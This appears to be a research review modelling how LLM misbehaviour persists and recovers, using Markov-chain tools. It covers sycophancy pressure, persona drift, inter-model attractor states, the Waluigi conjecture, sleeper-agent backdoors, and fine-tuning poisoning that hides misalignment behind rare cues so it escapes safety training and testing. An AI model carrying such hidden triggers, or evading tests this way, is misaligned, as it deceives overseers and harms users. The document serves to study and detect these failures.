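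In a larger chain, the difference is a sum of such terms, one for each eigenvalue below 1. Their weights depend on the push and on the behaviour the tester measures. If the push doesn't disturb the slowest mode, or the score doesn't depend on that mode, recovery looks fast even when the gap is tiny, so a fast recovery isn't evidence of a large gap. A slow recovery is still evidence of a small one.

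Recording the whole curve is better than recording a single recovery time. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), which gives an agent an artificial mood, defines recovery as the first turn with a mood score above zero after the score's lowest point. But a noisy score can cross zero by chance and fall back at the next turn.

### Return, a new level or continued drift

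A simple curve to fit is

difference after k steps = c + A × λ^k,

where c is the level at which the difference settles, A is the part that fades and λ is the factor by which it shrinks per step. The table shows four hypothetical agents, with differences from the control group in percentage points.

| Turns after the push | Return | New level | Slow return | Continued drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
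| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 29.7 | 29.0 | 61.5 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 19.8 | 18.4 | 63 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 15.5 | 12.8 | 66 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 72 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 5.5 | 90 |

A spectral gap describes a return to the old behaviour, whether fast or slow. In the "return" column, c is zero and λ is 0.8. The "slow return" column adds a second term that shrinks by only 1% per turn, so that agent's gap is at most 0.01.

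If a chain has fixed rates and can reach every state from every other, the effect of the push must eventually disappear. A permanent new level means one of these conditions fails. The push may have changed the rates, perhaps by leaving text in the context or a note in a file, or it may have moved the agent into a set of states it can't leave. In the "new level" column, λ describes only how quickly the agent settles at its new level. Continued drift suggests that the rates keep changing, in which case no single spectral gap describes the agent.

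Short experiments can't reliably separate these cases. At turn 10, the "new level" and "slow return" agents are 1.4 points apart, and distinguishing them would take about 3,600 conversations in each group. At turn 40 they are 5 points apart, and about 230 would be enough. Assuming that the difference must return to zero is also risky. An analyst who made this assumption and used the first ten turns of the "new level" column would estimate a relaxation time of about 10 turns and predict a difference of 0.7 points at turn 40, when the true value is 15.

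### When the push stays in the context

When a user withdraws a false claim, it stays in the conversation, and the model reads it again before every reply. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested how much this matters. A user argued more and more insistently for a fixed wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure. The experiment covered seven open models and 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro. It recorded the probability of the wrong answer in a clean conversation, under pressure, and after the request to ignore the pressure. The last column gives the retention ratio calculated from these probabilities.

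| Model and benchmark | Clean | Under pressure | After the request | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 10% | 93% | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 8% | 97% | 34% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 17% | 90% | 67% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 9% | 92% | 75% | 80% |

The same model can recover almost completely on one set of questions and only partly on another, so a recovery rate describes a particular model on a particular task.

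Shnaidman compared several ways of undoing the pressure, using a strict test of whether average behaviour matched that in the clean conversation. Asking the model to ignore the pressure and having the user admit the mistake each passed for 2 of the 14 pairs of model and benchmark. Replacing the history with a neutral summary passed for 11, and deleting it passed for all 14. In five pairs with a strong effect, the full history raised the probability of the wrong answer by 46 percentage points. Removing the two strongest messages reduced the increase to 28 points, and it fell to about zero only when all of them were removed.

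This is good evidence that the text carried the effect. However, the deleted history also contained the model's own wrong answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The experiment also gives no decay rate because it measured each conversation only once after the request. Mistral's 80% could be the first point on a curve with a relaxation time of five turns, or a level that would last for the rest of the conversation.

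*The Violation State* (2026) tracks behaviour over time. In the affected conversations with a multimodal chat product, a copyright violation led to refusals of later image requests. The product refused 39 of 40 requests in the first two minutes, and the refusal rate did not detectably decline over the longest span observed, about nine minutes. Only starting a new conversation cleared the effect. The paper interprets this as a flag on the whole session, which is plausible, but a state that takes several hours to fade would also show no detectable decline over nine minutes.

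### Bounded drift and reminders

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a finite level and that reminders can lower it. They measured the divergence D between a model's probabilities for the next tokens and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. In one task, a model rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made increasingly strong requests that conflicted with those rules. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The proposed recursion is

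D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t),

where g is the systematic change at the present level of divergence, η is bounded noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g pulls high values down and low values up, D fluctuates around a level D* at which the average change is zero.

Dongre and colleagues estimated this level by fitting a straight line, change = a + b × D, with intercept a and slope b. The estimated level is −a/b. Each departure from it is multiplied by 1 + b at the next turn, so 1 + b corresponds to the second eigenvalue.

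| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Multiplier 1 + b | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

If D were pure noise around a fixed average, with no memory, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one and the slope would be −1, so a negative slope does not by itself establish the restoring force that the paper infers from it. Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1. The last fit implies that departures from the level grow by 44% per turn while alternating in sign, which contradicts a stable level. An eight-turn conversation has only seven changes to fit, and the reported rank correlations match fits to seven points,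 so the slope estimates are very uncertain.

The paper also gives a bound on the distance from D*:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t × |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ).

Here ε is the largest possible noise, δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders and λ is between 0 and 1. If reminders are stronger than the noise, the right-hand side eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance. The recursion makes more sense if reminders move D* itself. With the straight-line fit, a constant reminder effect δ lowers D* by δ/|b|.

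The direct comparisons modestly support using reminders. When models played customers, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised ratings from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The paper describes a consistent fall in the estimated level with reminders, but its table shows a rise for Llama-3.1-70B. Neither task included removing a push and then measuring whether the model recovered.

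In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play a student with ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by turn 28 and still hadn't levelled off. The relaxation time is about 19 turns if the score was heading for zero, or about 11 if it was heading for 5. It would take longer conversations to tell which is right.

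In this experiment, the assigned persona pushes the model away from its default manner, and the decline is probably a return towards it. Across 1,200 conversations, repeating the persona description or giving a short reminder slowed the later decline by 22% to 38%, while instructions that named the behaviours to correct slowed it by 87%. Each intervention was visible to the model for only one reply. When interventions followed a fixed schedule, the score barely changed over four-turn intervals with an intervention and fell by about 5 points over those without one, though the intervals without one include the steep decline at the start. Leins and colleagues don't think their result contradicts bounded drift, because they measured the loss of a persona rather than divergence from another model.

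### Position along the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) looked for drift in the internal activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play hundreds of characters, then subtracted the average activations for those characters from those for the model's default persona. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it measures how closely its current persona resembles the default assistant.

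Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Position partly predicted harm. In a separate test, models that had moved further from the assistant end in their first reply were more likely to answer a harmful question in their second (r = 0.39 to 0.52).

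The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in its change since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. If so, a model should return quickly when the user goes back to coding. But the analysis didn't include the previous position as a predictor, so it can't measure persistence. If position didn't depend on the previous position and successive messages were unrelated, the latest message would explain about half as much of the variation in the change as in position, or 27% to 38%. The observed 10% is probably lower because neighbouring messages are similar, which also complicated the refusal results in *Old Habits Die Hard*. A recovery test would switch some therapy conversations to coding and compare them with conversations that had been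 about coding all along.

### Long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured drift without disturbing the session. They copied an agent's context at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it. The main questions invited a personal answer, such as the agent's favourite programming language. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 3, with 3 for a typical assistant reply that denies having preferences. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length. The drift score was the result with the filler minus the result with the real session.

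Seventeen of 23 models had an average drift score of at least 0.30 across 12 points in one session of 9,643 agent steps. The drift appeared early, after one step for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by step 25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it declined slightly over time across 57 sessions. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions produced about the same shift. The models therefore seem to respond to the kind of text in their context, and there is little sign of drift building up over thousands of steps.

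This may explain why compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary, didn't reliably reset the drift. Over 169 compactions, the average change in drift was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.019. A summary of a coding session is still about coding, whereas the neutral summaries in Shnaidman's experiment left out the user's arguments for the wrong answer, which is probably why they worked better.

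Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens had a much larger effect. The exchange contains a reminder that the model is an AI without preferences and an example of a one-line answer to a coding request. The table gives average scores for four Claude models.

| Model | Filler text | Real session | Real session plus exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
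| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

Ding and colleagues describe this as restoring the assistant persona, but the models overshoot their scores in the filler condition. Opus 4.1's score tripled even though it hadn't drifted. The exchange is better understood as a second push, towards the answers that the scoring rewards, which moves the models' scores to a new level. Similar exchanges without the reminder also raised scores, but by much less.

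One exchange can have a lasting effect on one behaviour and a temporary effect on another. In tests on Claude Sonnet 5, scores on the personal questions stayed close to 3 for 100 further messages. The same exchange also raised the share of replies in a required format, by 12.9 percentage points at first and by 3.3 points about 100 messages later. If that effect fades exponentially to zero, its relaxation time is about 73 messages, though the interval around this estimate would be wide.

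The size of the drift is less certain than its presence in some models. Over the 57 sessions, the average score for Sonnet 5 ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 depending on which of five models acted as judge. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a drift score of 1.20 and GPT-6 had 0.01. Admitting to a favourite programming language is harmless, so these results don't measure recovery from harmful behaviour.

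### Normal replies from an agent that has not recovered

A model can appear to recover when only its visible behaviour has changed. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and checked for new tasks at scheduled intervals. After several checks, the agent ignored its persona and referred to Paul as someone else. A software fault had left out the system prompt describing Paul whenever a session resumed, though the conversation history was still there.

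Without the description, 37 of 40 test sessions failed in at least one way, such as by treating Paul as another person. With the description present at every turn, none of 20 failed. The number of automatic checks made little difference. All ten sessions tested after one check failed, as did all ten tested after 15, so the failure did not build up gradually. In follow-up sessions, a conversation with a person could preserve the persona for at least one turn without the description.

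Restoring the description brought the persona back in all 10 sessions where this was tried. Contradicting the agent, as its user had done in the original incident, restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. Even those recoveries were misleading. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 seemingly recovered agents in a larger follow-up who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description.

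A tester who labelled each reply "normal" or "abnormal" would have recorded 18 recoveries. But the "normal" label covered two hidden states of the chain, and agents in those states could respond differently to the next automatic check. A recovery test should therefore include questions or tasks that reveal whether the hidden state has changed back. It should also repeat the original conditions to see whether the failure returns more easily.

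### Where conversations between models end up

In an open-ended conversation between two models, there is no user to push them back towards ordinary tasks. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of the same model and others between two different models. They converted each reply into a vector of 384 numbers, subtracted the average for the topic and compared the final replies.

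When copies of the same model debated each other, they tended to end in a region typical of that model. Ko and Geiping call this pattern attractor-like. It also appeared without assigned sides, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds. When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself, so the endpoint depends on the partner as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most.

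Their main separation score is weaker evidence than it seems. For each model, it divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The paper treats values above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two clusters equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. With S_A and S_B for the two spreads,

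score = 1 + S_B/S_A + (distance between centres)²/S_A.

This score is above 1 for any data with some spread. Two clusters that overlap completely and have equal spreads score 2, and half of the reported scores are below 2. The plots and repeated runs are more convincing evidence that models have characteristic endpoints.

A better-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. As Ko and Geiping recount, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. Conversations reliably reach this state, but the 90% figure doesn't measure the exit rate. Testers could measure it by interrupting such conversations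 with an ordinary coding task, then letting the copies talk freely again.

Endpoints can cluster even if the conversations haven't reached a stationary distribution. Each debate in Ko and Geiping's experiment began with a neutral statement about its topic, so similar endpoints may partly reflect similar starts. Because a stationary distribution doesn't depend on the start, testers could begin some conversations with another model's typical final replies and check whether the results converge. They would also have to continue the conversations, perhaps to turns 40 and 80, and check that the share of conversations in each region stops changing.

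The behaviour that dominates at turn 20 may be uncommon in the long run. Suppose two copies of a model talk to each other and quickly settle into polite agreement. At each turn, the chance of moving from agreement to repetitive praise is 0.001, and the chance of moving back is 0.0001. At turn 20, about 98% of conversations are still in agreement, and a test of 100 conversations has a 14% chance of finding no praise. In the long run, the copies spend 91% of their turns in praise. The relaxation time is 909 turns, so a 20-turn test ends long before the proportions of agreement and praise settle. Starting some conversations in praise would expose the problem, because 99.8% of them would stay there for all 20 turns.

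## Judging whether intermittent or sleeper-like misbehaviour comes from a metastable mode

An agent that misbehaves now and then, or only long after testing, may have a metastable harmful mode, but four other mechanisms can produce similar logs. A feature of the input may trigger the harm, the agent may make independent errors, some sessions may be riskier than others from the start, or behaviour may change once the context or workload passes a threshold. These mechanisms call for different remedies. For example, starting a new session ends a mode that is held in the context, but it doesn't help against a trigger that the next user types again.

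### Five explanations for the same prevalence

Each hypothetical agent in the table is harmful in 1% of its steps.

| Explanation | How the agent works | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Metastable mode | Entry rate 0.0001, exit rate 0.0099 | Memoryless, 101 steps on average |
| Fixed trigger | Harmful exactly when the input contains a certain phrase, as 1% of inputs do | 1.01 steps on average |
| Independent slips | 1% chance of harm at every step | 1.01 steps on average |
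| Differences between sessions | 20% chance per step in one session out of 20, none in the rest | 1.2 steps, all in a few sessions |
| Threshold | 20% chance per step in the last five steps of each 100-step session, when the context is longest | 1.2 steps, all late in a session |

If an analyst pools the labels and fits a two-state chain, the second eigenvalue is 0.99 for the agent with a mode, 0.19 for both the risky sessions and the threshold, and 0 for both the trigger and the slips. The analyst can use the timing of the harm to distinguish the risky sessions from the threshold, but can't distinguish the trigger from the slips using labels alone. An analyst who has only the labels could also mistake a trigger for a mode. If the trigger phrase were instead a topic that users typically discuss for 100 messages, the trigger agent would have about the same eigenvalue as the agent with a mode.

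Experiments separate the five more reliably. The tester picks a random harmful step from the log and gives the agent the same input again under four conditions. The table shows the chance that the reply is harmful.

| Explanation | Same session, restored to just before the step | New session | New session with neutral text of the same length | Same session, harmful replies replaced by ordinary ones |
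|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastable mode | 98% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Fixed trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Independent slips | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Differences between sessions | 20% | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Threshold | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

No two rows of the table are the same. Fifty attempts per condition are usually enough to tell a 20% chance of a harmful reply from a 1% chance, since the first produces about ten harmful replies and the second produces none or one. The last column is a version of the replay test described earlier. It assumes that the conversation carries the mode, so if an agent has memory files, the tester has to replace those too. The row for differences between sessions assumes that the new session gets a random new task.

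Real cases can combine two mechanisms, as in the earlier example where a malicious message starts an episode and a note in memory sustains it. The first harmful step would then appear to come from a trigger, and later steps from a mode. Testers should therefore run the four conditions on both the first step of an episode and a step from the middle.

### Why a trigger has no eigenvalue of its own

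Suppose each input independently contains the trigger with probability q, and a step is harmful exactly when its input contains the trigger. The next step is then harmful with probability q whatever the agent did at the last step. Both rows of the transition matrix are therefore the same, so the second eigenvalue is zero and the gap is 1, as for independent slips. With q = 0.001, 0.1% of steps are harmful, and harm keeps returning for as long as triggers arrive. If the trigger works only with probability r, the prevalence falls to qr and the eigenvalue is still zero.

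Steps in this model are independent, so measuring persistence cannot reveal the trigger. A log of a billion steps without triggers or harm is equally likely whether the trigger always causes harm or never does, so it provides no evidence about the trigger's effect. The upper limit of 3/n on the entry rate holds only for inputs like the ones tested. Even when the test inputs come from real use, a trigger that occurs in one input in a million has a 90% chance of being absent from 100,000 of them.

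A trigger can be a condition on the input's meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes versions of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were trained to misbehave only when the input meets one or more such conditions. One version ignores the user's request and replies with one of 30 quotations from the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. About 5% of the training examples met the conditions, and an equal share narrowly missed them, which taught the model exactly where the boundary lies. Combined conditions can be very rare in ordinary use. If two independent conditions each hold in 1% of inputs, both hold in 0.01%, and a test of 10,000 random inputs has a 37% chance of missing the combination.

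If a trigger stays in the input for several steps, appearing with probability q per step and disappearing with probability s, the second eigenvalue is 1 − q − s, but this reflects persistence in the input, not in the model. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a possible case. In one 86-turn conversation, a chat model repeatedly declined to analyse its own provider and that provider's policies, yet did comparable work on other companies and topics. Refusals that come and go with the topic suggest a response to input, although the title calls them "state-dependent". The evidence is limited to one conversation with one model, and Lee makes no claim about the cause.

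### Sleeper agents and misalignment that returns in context

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known artificial example of a trigger, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to hide a harmful behaviour until a trigger appeared. The behaviour survived safety training. One possible reason, under the trigger model, is that the harmful output never appears when training uses inputs without the trigger, so training cannot penalise it.

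A deliberate backdoor belongs in the trigger row of the table because it is built to respond to a trigger. The length of its episodes depends on where the trigger appears. A trigger in one user message may affect only one reply, but a trigger in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a session) is present at every step. Harm would then last the whole session and return in each new session with the same prompt. An analyst who saw these long harmful runs in a log and didn't know about the prompt could easily mistake them for a metastable mode.

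More recent work shows that such triggers can arise by accident. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of preventing this: mixing the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and rewriting the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. All three made the models look safe or nearly safe on standard questions, but the misbehaviour often came back when a question resembled the training data.

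In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were normal. They then asked the model pairs of questions and collected 100 answers to each. None of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% were when the question mentioned the maritime industry. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

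The table gives results from several of the experiments. The cue is the feature that the question shares with the training data.

| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat data | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat data | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
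| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Mention of a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The result for later training on good data is the weakest. A rate of 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400, and most came from two of the eight questions. This training had therefore removed most of the triggered misbehaviour as well. The teaching result also depends on the model, since GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the same cue.

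The set of triggers can be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. They also used inoculation prompting, adding an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing in the hope that the model would link the odd answers to that instruction. Without any system prompt, nine of ten trained models almost never gave Hitler as their name. With the original instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Prompts with a similar form also triggered the answer, including some that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. For one prompt about being funny, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% among models that differed only in their random training seed.

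These experiments show convincingly that the input controls the behaviour, because the same model answers the same question differently when the cue is present. But each question started a new conversation, so they don't show whether a model that has suggested stealing cargo would stay misaligned after the user changed the subject. The replay test could answer this by taking a misaligned and an ordinary answer to the same fishing question and following each with an unrelated question.

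At these rates, a cue can also go undetected even when it appears in the test. If 1% of user questions concern the sea and 5% of the answers to those are misaligned, 0.05% of all answers are misaligned. A test of 1,000 typical questions then has a 61% chance of finding no misaligned answers. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind these experiments, was hopeful that tools for reading a model's activations could show that a backdoor has become active, but less optimistic that they could find an inactive backdoor or work out its trigger.

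### Slips that accumulate and sessions that differ

Independent slips are the default for a system that samples its tokens at random, but an agent's slips may affect its later steps. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same tasks in 11 families of models. Successful runs of a task tend to use similar tools in a similar way. Random choices can lead a capable agent away from that path, and the failures are explained by a departure that builds up gradually over the run, not by a single early mistake. If this is right, the randomness comes from sampling, but the steps are not independent, since each departure makes the next more likely. This conclusion assumes that no other factor affects both the random variation between runs and their success.

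Repeated runs also help separate random slips from differences between tasks. If one task fails in all ten runs and another succeeds in all ten, the task matters more than chance, but if every task fails in about half its runs, chance within runs matters more. The same comparison works for harmful behaviour, but it needs many more runs when the behaviour is rare.

Differences between sessions may be small for some behaviours. Ding and colleagues studied changes in reply length during coding sessions and found that differences between sessions, rather than within them, accounted for 2.9% of the variation across four Claude models, and at most 12.7% for any one model. But they studied only three sessions, and reply length is a poor guide to harm. In the hypothetical agent with risky sessions, only one session in 20 is dangerous, so a sample of three would include no dangerous session 86% of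 the time.

### Failures that start at a threshold

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, looked for a point at which a slightly larger task makes an agent fail completely. They built three simulated environments: a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers, a maze of rooms with locked doors, and a chain of tool calls that depend on each other. They varied how many things the agent had to keep track of and how strongly its actions depended on them. The main experiment had 100 runs at each of 16 settings. After every step, the agent wrote down its view of the current situation so they could compare it with the actual situation.

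In the puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 items to track and never with 20 or more. A finer search showed that its success rate dropped at about 14 items. The estimates for the other models were 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 9.8 for Llama-3 70B.

Song and Cai argue that gradually accumulating errors would make success decline smoothly, so the sharp drop points to a limit on how much the agent can track. But independent slips can also cause a sharp drop in long tasks. If an agent has to get 40 steps right in a row, its chance of success is the 40th power of its success rate per step:

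| Error rate per step | Chance that all 40 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.5% |

Raising the error rate from 0.1% to 5% is enough to turn near-certain success into near-certain failure. The choice of environment may also exaggerate the effect, because a puzzle could be selected for the main tests only if it showed a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings in a pilot study.

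The step-by-step records are more informative than the success rates. In 71% to 78% of failed runs near the drop, the agent's view of the situation went wrong before its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. In the puzzle, the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5's view fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 39% at that action. The visible failure therefore follows a change in a hidden state, which is evidence that the agent loses track of the situation, though a decline over several steps also fits errors that compound.

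These are task failures, with no harmful intent or outcome. If harmful behaviour had a comparable threshold, its entry and exit rates would depend on the load, so a spectral gap estimated from small tasks would not apply to large ones. The next experiment should reduce the load after the agent has failed. If the agent recovers at once, the load alone was responsible. If it keeps acting on a false record of the situation, crossing the threshold started the failure and the record sustains it, as retries sustained the server outage described earlier. Song and Cai leave recovery to future work.

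### The argument that harmful characters are nearly absorbing

The best-known argument for a metastable harmful mode in chatbots is a blog post by Cleo Nardo, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, from March 2023. Nardo treats a language model as a writer of characters. A prompt that describes a polite, obedient assistant fits a character who really is polite (a "luigi"), but it also fits one who is only pretending (a "waluigi", after the villain in Nintendo's games). The model's replies are then a mixture of what the two would write. The argument continues in four steps:

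1. A pretender will sometimes drop the act, so the mixture has some chance of producing a rebellious reply.
2. A sincere character would never write that reply, so once it is in the conversation, the sincere character is ruled out.
3. A polite reply doesn't rule out the pretender in the same way, because pretenders are polite too.
4. The mixture can therefore collapse into the pretender but not into the sincere character, and the longer a conversation lasts, the more likely the collapse.

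In Markov chain terms, the claim is that the harmful character is a nearly absorbing set, with an exit rate close to zero. A later post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, calls this claim the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture and separates it from the Waluigi Effect, which is that training a model to have some property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. The effect concerns the entry rate, so it could be real even if harmful episodes were short. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models the effect by treating the model as a combination of subagents and working out how they change when training constrains the whole.

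Nardo's follow-up, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, includes a toy model that makes the conjecture precise. The model writes only friendly and unfriendly tokens, and its context window holds only the last K of them. The luigi always writes friendly tokens. The waluigi writes either kind until an unfriendly token appears in the window, and from then on writes only unfriendly ones. At each step, the model weighs the two characters by Bayes' rule, using the tokens in the window. In the long run, the window contains only unfriendly tokens.

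An example shows how much this depends on the window. Suppose the characters are equally likely at first, the waluigi reveals itself with probability 1/2 per token, and the window length K is 10 tokens. About half of all conversations turn unfriendly within the first ten tokens. In the rest, the ten friendly tokens reduce the odds of a waluigi to 1 to 1,024, so the next token has a 1/2,050 chance of being unfriendly. With unlimited memory, the odds would keep halving with each friendly token, and half of all conversations would stay friendly forever. With a window of ten, old evidence drops out as fast as new evidence arrives, so the chance stays at 1/2,050 per token and collapse is certain eventually. The second eigenvalue is 1 − 1/2,050, or about 0.9995.

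The mean wait for collapse roughly doubles with every token added to the window. With K = 20 it is about 2.1 million tokens, so for this waluigi the certainty of collapse soon stops mattering in practice. A waluigi that reveals itself less often is harder to rule out. If it does so with probability 0.001 per token and the window holds 1,000 tokens, a full window of friendly text still leaves a 27% chance of a waluigi, and the mean wait is only about 3,700 tokens.

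The toy model assumes that an exposed waluigi never acts friendly again, which is the part of the conjecture that most needs to be established. If the waluigi instead keeps choosing at random after exposure, with K = 10, ten friendly tokens in a row will eventually clear the window. This takes 2,046 tokens on average, about as long as the wait for a collapse. The harmful set is still long-lived, but it is no longer absorbing, and the model spends about half its time outside it.

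Nardo's evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which in early 2023 became rude or hostile in some conversations. In a published list of examples, the chatbot switched from polite to rude but never back. This is weak evidence about the exit rate, because people share the conversations that went badly and often stop soon afterwards. If the list contained ten conversations with five further turns each, 50 turns without a return would limit the exit rate to at most about 6% per turn. That limit would be consistent with rude episodes that last 17 turns on average, or longer, including episodes that never end.

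In the follow-up, Nardo qualified the claim, saying that harmful characters are neither the only absorbing sets nor the most likely ones. A model can also end up repeating "the dog and the dog and" endlessly. If ordinary conversations fell into such loops nine times as often as into a harmful character, only a tenth would end in the harmful character. A harmful mode could still be sticky, but it no longer follows that every long enough conversation reaches it.

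### Context as evidence about the character

A related theory explains the same behaviour without absorbing states. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, also describe a model as a mixture, with a badly behaved part of weight α and a well-behaved part of weight 1 − α. Text in the context shifts the weights. If each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies its odds by e^β, then after n such sentences

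log odds of the bad part ≈ β × n − ln(1/α).

The weight of the bad part follows an S-shaped curve that passes one half at n = ln(1/α)/β. For models in the Llama family, they estimate that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and that β is between 5 and 20. With values of 20 and 5, the bad part starts with a weight of two in a billion:

| Harmful sentences in the context | Weight of the bad part |
|---|---|
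| 0 | 0.0000002% |
| 3 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

A gradual build-up of evidence therefore looks like a sudden switch. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, the switch came after about three sentences, and a standard prompt asking for good behaviour delayed it by about one sentence. Since nobody can extract the two parts of the mixture from a real model, Wolf and colleagues used a version fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad part. The results agree with the theory, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the model contains such a mixture.

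*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) supports the S-shaped curve with tests of five kinds of persona. Adding more examples to the context produced a sudden change in behaviour. Adding a vector to the model's activations shifted the point where this change happened, in proportion to the vector's size. This fits a theory in which the context supplies evidence and the vector changes the starting odds.

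The theory can account for the rude chatbot. Rude replies stay in the context and count as evidence for a rude character, which makes further rudeness more likely. Wolf and colleagues show that a user needs more text to corrupt a model over several turns than in a single prompt, because each of the model's good replies makes misbehaviour less likely.

However, it makes different predictions about leaving the harmful state. Exits from a metastable mode are memoryless, so the chance of leaving doesn't depend on how long the system has been there. If the context supplies the evidence, a longer harmful stretch should take more good text to undo. With the numbers above, and with each good sentence lowering the log odds by 5, bringing the weight back to 50% takes one good sentence after five harmful ones and six after ten. The order of the sentences should also hardly matter if each one counts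 as separate evidence. Testers could check both predictions by adding controlled amounts of good text to harmful conversations.

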